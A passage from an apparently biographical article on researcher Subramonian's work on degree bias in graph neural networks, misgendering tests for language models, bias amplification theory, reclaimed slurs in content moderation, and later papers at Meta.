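The link between degree and collision probability is also exact only for one layer. With more layers, the result depends on how the neighbors connect, and according to the appendix, a rigorous link has not yet been established. The theory covers linearized GNNs, which omit the nonlinear steps that real GNNs use between layers.

Tests on eight real networks fill some of these gaps by measuring actual errors in GNNs that include the nonlinear steps. The networks had between about 2,300 and 34,500 nodes and covered citations, research collaborations, products bought together and Wikipedia pages. The researchers trained three kinds of GNN, each with three layers. One used plain averaging, one used symmetric scaling, and one learned how much weight to give each neighbor. On the six citation, collaboration and product networks, well-connected nodes generally had lower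 errors, and their random walks collided less often, as the theory predicts.

The two Wikipedia networks showed no such bias. The task was to predict how much traffic a page gets, and linked pages often belong to different traffic classes. More neighbors therefore bring more mixed evidence, which keeps prediction homogeneity near zero. This result supports the theory well, since a simple rule that more links mean fewer errors would have failed here. But the tests are correlational and did not vary a node's collision probability while holding its other properties fixed, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes.

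The models also came close to perfect accuracy on their training data, given enough time. This counts against one of the 11 explanations, that GNNs cannot tell nodes of different degrees apart.

Subramonian and colleagues did not build a remedy, but they listed four goals for one. It should:

- give poorly connected nodes more varied neighborhoods, for example by adding links
- give them as many neighbors of their own class as other nodes have
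- make their representations more like those of well-connected nodes
- help the model learn about them at the same speed.

They added that some systems should not be made more accurate for people with few links. In a surveillance tool, for example, greater accuracy would only invade those people's privacy further.

### Later work on degree bias

Studies since 2024 have found the same bias in newer kinds of model. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found it in GNNs designed to resist attacks, where it was sometimes worse. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) found it in a graph transformer tested on two product networks. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on nodes with fewer links than those used in training. Even the most robust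 method lost an average of 6.75 percentage points of accuracy across six networks. Part of that loss may come from the change in degree between training and testing rather than from low degree itself.

Some researchers have used the 2024 analysis to design remedies. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites it as a detailed account of the causes. The 2025 paper's method teaches the model which nodes share a class, so that a node with few links can learn from similar nodes elsewhere in the network, and gives more weight to the difficult cases.

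Others have refined the explanation. Under the theory in *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025), links still help when neighbors share a node's class, but they can also help when nearly all neighbors belong to other classes, because the model can learn from that pattern too. Links hurt when neighbors are an even mixture of the two, and they hurt well-connected nodes most. The Wikipedia result may therefore not apply to every network in which nodes of different classes connect.

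Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, tested six GNNs on five datasets and found that nodes with similar neighbors tend to be easier to classify, even when such nodes are rare. This is evidence that prediction homogeneity matters. But they could often correct the errors on nodes with dissimilar neighbors by retraining only the model's last layer, so message passing had not destroyed the information needed to classify them. Their study was not about nodes with few links, but if the same is true of those nodes, a developer could fix some of the bias without adding links to the network. That would take fewer resources and would not invent relationships between people.

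## Language research, the dissertation and the move to Meta, 2022 to 2026

While working on graph neural networks at UCLA, Subramonian interned at Microsoft Research in 2022 and at Meta in 2024. During the Meta internship, they did the work for *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) with three co-authors from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. One of the three, Levent Sagun, had also co-written the link prediction paper.

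Subramonian lists a UCLA fellowship from 2021, a National Science Foundation fellowship from 2022 and an Amazon Science Hub Fellowship from 2024. UCLA also nominated them in 2024 for doctoral fellowships from Google, JP Morgan and Two Sigma, but they list these only as nominations. The Google nomination came three years after Queer in AI stopped accepting sponsorship from the company.

### The dissertation

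Subramonian's three-part dissertation, *On the Contextual Unfairness of Modern Machine Learning*, studies unfairness in models that interpret an item through its context. For a GNN, the context is links. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, it is the other words in a text. Context makes unfairness harder to study in both kinds of model. For example, an LLM can write almost anything, so an automatic test may miss some unfair output.

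The first part covers the research on missing data, link prediction and degree bias. The middle part examines the measurement validity of tests for misgendering by LLMs, meaning whether the tests measure what researchers say they measure. The last part is an attempt to explain exactly how design choices and data produce unfairness in a much simpler kind of neural network. The abstract describes major difficulties even with these simpler networks, which suggests that a similar theory of LLMs is far off.

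### Two tests for misgendering

Subramonian had already co-written *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023), a critique of how NLP researchers define their tasks and measure performance, and a critique of how they use the word "democratization". Another paper reviewed how fairness research treats intersectionality, the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism interact.

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) appeared at COLM, a conference on language models. It examined the two kinds of tests researchers had been using for misgendering. Researchers had sometimes used one kind to draw conclusions about what the other measures.

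A fill-in test gives the model a passage with a gap, such as "Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Reise was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The researcher tries "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in the gap and checks which version the model rates as most probable. Dev and colleagues had tested BERT in much the same way in 2021. In a writing test, the model continues a passage and a program checks the first pronoun in the new text, passing the model if there is none.

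Subramonian and colleagues converted three existing datasets, each made for one kind of test, so that they could run both kinds on the same material. For the Reise passage, they ended the text just before the gap and let the model continue. To convert in the other direction, they took a model's continuation and tried different pronouns in it. They used six open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families.

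The two tests gave conflicting verdicts in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% of cases where the person's pronoun was "xe". Two tests can agree this often by chance if models usually pass both. If models passed each of two unrelated tests 90% of the time, the tests would conflict in only 18% of cases.

The researchers therefore also calculated correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On the dataset with the Reise passage, when models wrote their own text from the gap onward, all but one correlation was within 0.1 of zero. On TANGO, a dataset designed for writing tests, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, but TANGO's fill-in passages came from the models' own writing, so the two tests were not independent.

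According to the paper's appendix, a model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it gives the correct pronoun a 60% probability and the other pronouns share the remaining 40%. It will usually pass the fill-in test because the correct pronoun is the most probable. But when the model writes, it picks words at random according to their probabilities, so it will use a wrong pronoun about four times in ten. The fill-in test also takes into account the words after the gap, which the model might never have written.

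Two of the authors then read 2,400 continuations. Both judged the same 200 of these and agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. The program's results matched theirs less often for many of the models. It missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text, and it could not detect when a different pronoun referred to a different person.

They also found behavior that the program was not designed to detect. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or job title, and the larger Llama model did this especially when the pronoun was "xe", so a model can pass the writing test on "xe" without ever using it. After a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his, some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl, which a test that checks only pronouns would miss. A longer list of forbidden words would not catch every such error, because whether a gendered word is wrong depends on the person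 and the situation.

Subramonian and colleagues advise developers to choose a test that matches how people will use the model, to look beyond pronouns, and to involve the people most affected by misgendering. They recommend testing conversational systems in conversation, so by their own standard neither of these tests is enough for a chatbot.

The study covered only English and one neopronoun, and it assumed that each person uses a single set of pronouns. It also left out a newer method in which one LLM judges another's output. The study provides strong evidence that researchers should not substitute one test for the other, but weaker evidence about which test is more accurate, because the human judgments came from two people and covered only the writing test.

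### When a single model widens the gap

Bias amplification means that a model shows larger differences between groups than the data it learned from. To measure it, Subramonian and colleagues first train a separate model for each of two groups and compare the models' errors on new data. This gap is their estimate of the difference already present in the data. They then train one joint model on both groups and compare its errors for each:

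amplification = gap under the joint model / gap between the separate models

A value above 1 means that the joint model widens the gap, and a value below 1 means that it narrows it.

They studied ridge regression with random projections, a model simple enough to solve mathematically. It randomly mixes the features (the facts recorded about each person) into a chosen number of new ones, then predicts a result as a weighted sum of these. The number of new features sets the model's size. A penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. The model resembles a neural network with one hidden layer, but lacks the nonlinear steps that let real networks learn complicated patterns.

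They used free probability theory, a branch of mathematics that describes very large random matrices, to derive formulas for each group's error. The formulas apply when the numbers of examples, features and weights are all large and stay in fixed proportion. Subramonian also lists a preprint, *auto-fpt*, on automating such calculations.

The theory predicts that a joint model can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. Balancing a dataset is therefore not always enough. Several other things matter:

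- **Model size.** If there are more features than training examples, the joint model's gap peaks when it has about as many weights as examples. It then falls, but amplification stays above 1 even in very large models.
- **Number of features.** Large models amplify bias most when the number of features is close to the number of examples.
- **Training time.** In the cases they examined, longer training increased amplification in models with more weights than examples but narrowed the gap in smaller ones. Near the boundary, the gap first narrowed and then widened, so stopping early could help.
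- **Irrelevant features.** If some features vary only in the minority group and are of little use for prediction, that group can have higher errors that a larger model does not remove.

Noise in the labels, meaning random error in the recorded answers, also matters. The paper gives a short formula for a special case with two equally large groups, where fewer features carry most of the information about the first group. If *c* is the second group's label noise divided by the first group's, then approximately

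amplification = *c* / |*c* − 1|

Suppose *c* is 2. By the paper's formulas, the separate models' errors are in the ratio 1 to 2, a gap of 1. Under the joint model, the first group's error falls to about 0 and the second group's stays at 2, so the gap is 2 and amplification is 2 / 1 = 2. Neither group is worse off. If *c* is 1.1, the gap grows from 0.1 to 1.1 and amplification is 11, largely because the original gap was so small. A high value alone does not show that a joint model harms anyone, so a developer should also check each group's error.

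On artificial data, the formulas closely matched the measured errors, although some of the larger values varied considerably between runs. The researchers also trained a more realistic network to tell low digits from high ones in Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in red or green. They treated color as the group and reversed the labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green digits.

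Here the joint model narrowed the gap, as the theory predicted. A model trained only on green digits learned from many wrong labels, while the joint model could also learn from the more reliable labels on red digits. When the researchers enlarged the network, the joint model's gap fell and leveled off, again as predicted. The gap between the separate models did not shrink, and explaining that would require a more complicated version of the theory than the one they used.

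It is unclear whether any of this carries over to large models. The researchers did not test an LLM, and they note that the simplified model often cannot learn even one unit of a standard nonlinear network. The theory assumes that the data roughly follow a bell curve, that researchers mostly know who belongs to which group, and that no features are missing, so it does not cover the incomplete records that Subramonian studied in work on missing data. Measuring amplification directly also requires training a separate model for each group, which would be very expensive for an LLM. The theory is more useful as a warning that larger models and balanced data can fail to remove a gap than as a way to predict the gap in a chatbot.

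### Reclaimed slurs and automated moderation

Both the misgendering tests and the theory assume that someone can say which outputs are errors. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study of reclaimed slurs, shows how hard that can be. A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it themselves, for example to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked people from the targeted communities to judge posts containing the f-word (an anti-gay slur), the n-word or the b-word. Subramonian is the third of seven authors.

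The researchers collected about 12,000 posts and chose 100 texts for each slur. They recruited participants through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and received 21 completed responses. Participants said whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it targeted and what the context was. They also said whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech, first assuming its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming they did not.

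The table shows overall agreement among participants on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last two columns show the average difference between the share of participants who would report a text and its score from Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for attacks on identity.

| Slur | Agreement among participants | Distance from tool, author in the group | Distance from tool, author outside it |
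|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A score of 0.80 counts as high agreement, so all three figures are very low. Participants agreed somewhat more on whether a use was derogatory, but even there the highest score was 0.33.

The tool came closest to participants' views of the n-word when they imagined that the author was not Black. It scored every text containing that word at least 0.40. This supports complaints from Black users that moderation systems suppress their ordinary speech. For the f-word, the tool was about equally far from participants' views in both cases. One post it scored much too highly used the word as British slang for cigarettes.

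Chance and colleagues conclude that members of a community hold different views of reclaimed language, and that developers should not treat their answers as a single correct standard. Seven interviews support this. One trans participant, for instance, did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. But some of the disagreement may have come from the task. Participants received no training and saw isolated posts without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. Some also found it hard to distinguish the types of reclamation.

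The sample is small, and the researchers do not claim that it represents the communities. The paper is inconsistent about the size of two groups. It usually gives six participants for the f-word and nine for the b-word, which matches the totals in its count of missing answers, but one passage reverses these numbers. It consistently gives six for the n-word.

The results complicate the case for participatory design that Subramonian and other Queer in AI organizers made in 2021. Involving affected people can reveal mistakes that outsiders miss, but it does not settle what a system should do when those people disagree. Knowing more about authors might help a moderation system interpret their posts, but Chance and colleagues oppose using software to predict authors' identities because that would support surveillance. They see more promise in systems that allow for several reasonable judgments,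 perhaps with smaller models for particular communities.

### At Meta

Subramonian had once planned to become a professor, but by November 25, 2025, was working at FAIR, according to the affiliation on *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025). Among papers from 2026, the slur study lists UCLA, *Queer NLP* lists Queer in AI, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists Subramonian as an independent researcher. These affiliations do not show that Subramonian left Meta, because authors may name the institution where they did the research or keep a side project separate from their job.

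Their recent papers cover a wider range of subjects than the dissertation. *Strong Model Collapse*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2025 conference paper by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng, Subramonian and Julia Kempe, is about how training on data generated by other models can damage a model.

*OpenApps* tests agents, AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing. Ullrich and colleagues, who list Subramonian as a secondary contributor, changed the appearance and content of six simple apps and found that one agent's average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version.

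*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which has 37 authors, examines 60 standard tests of language models. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half could no longer reliably distinguish between the best models, and that keeping the test questions private did little to prevent this.
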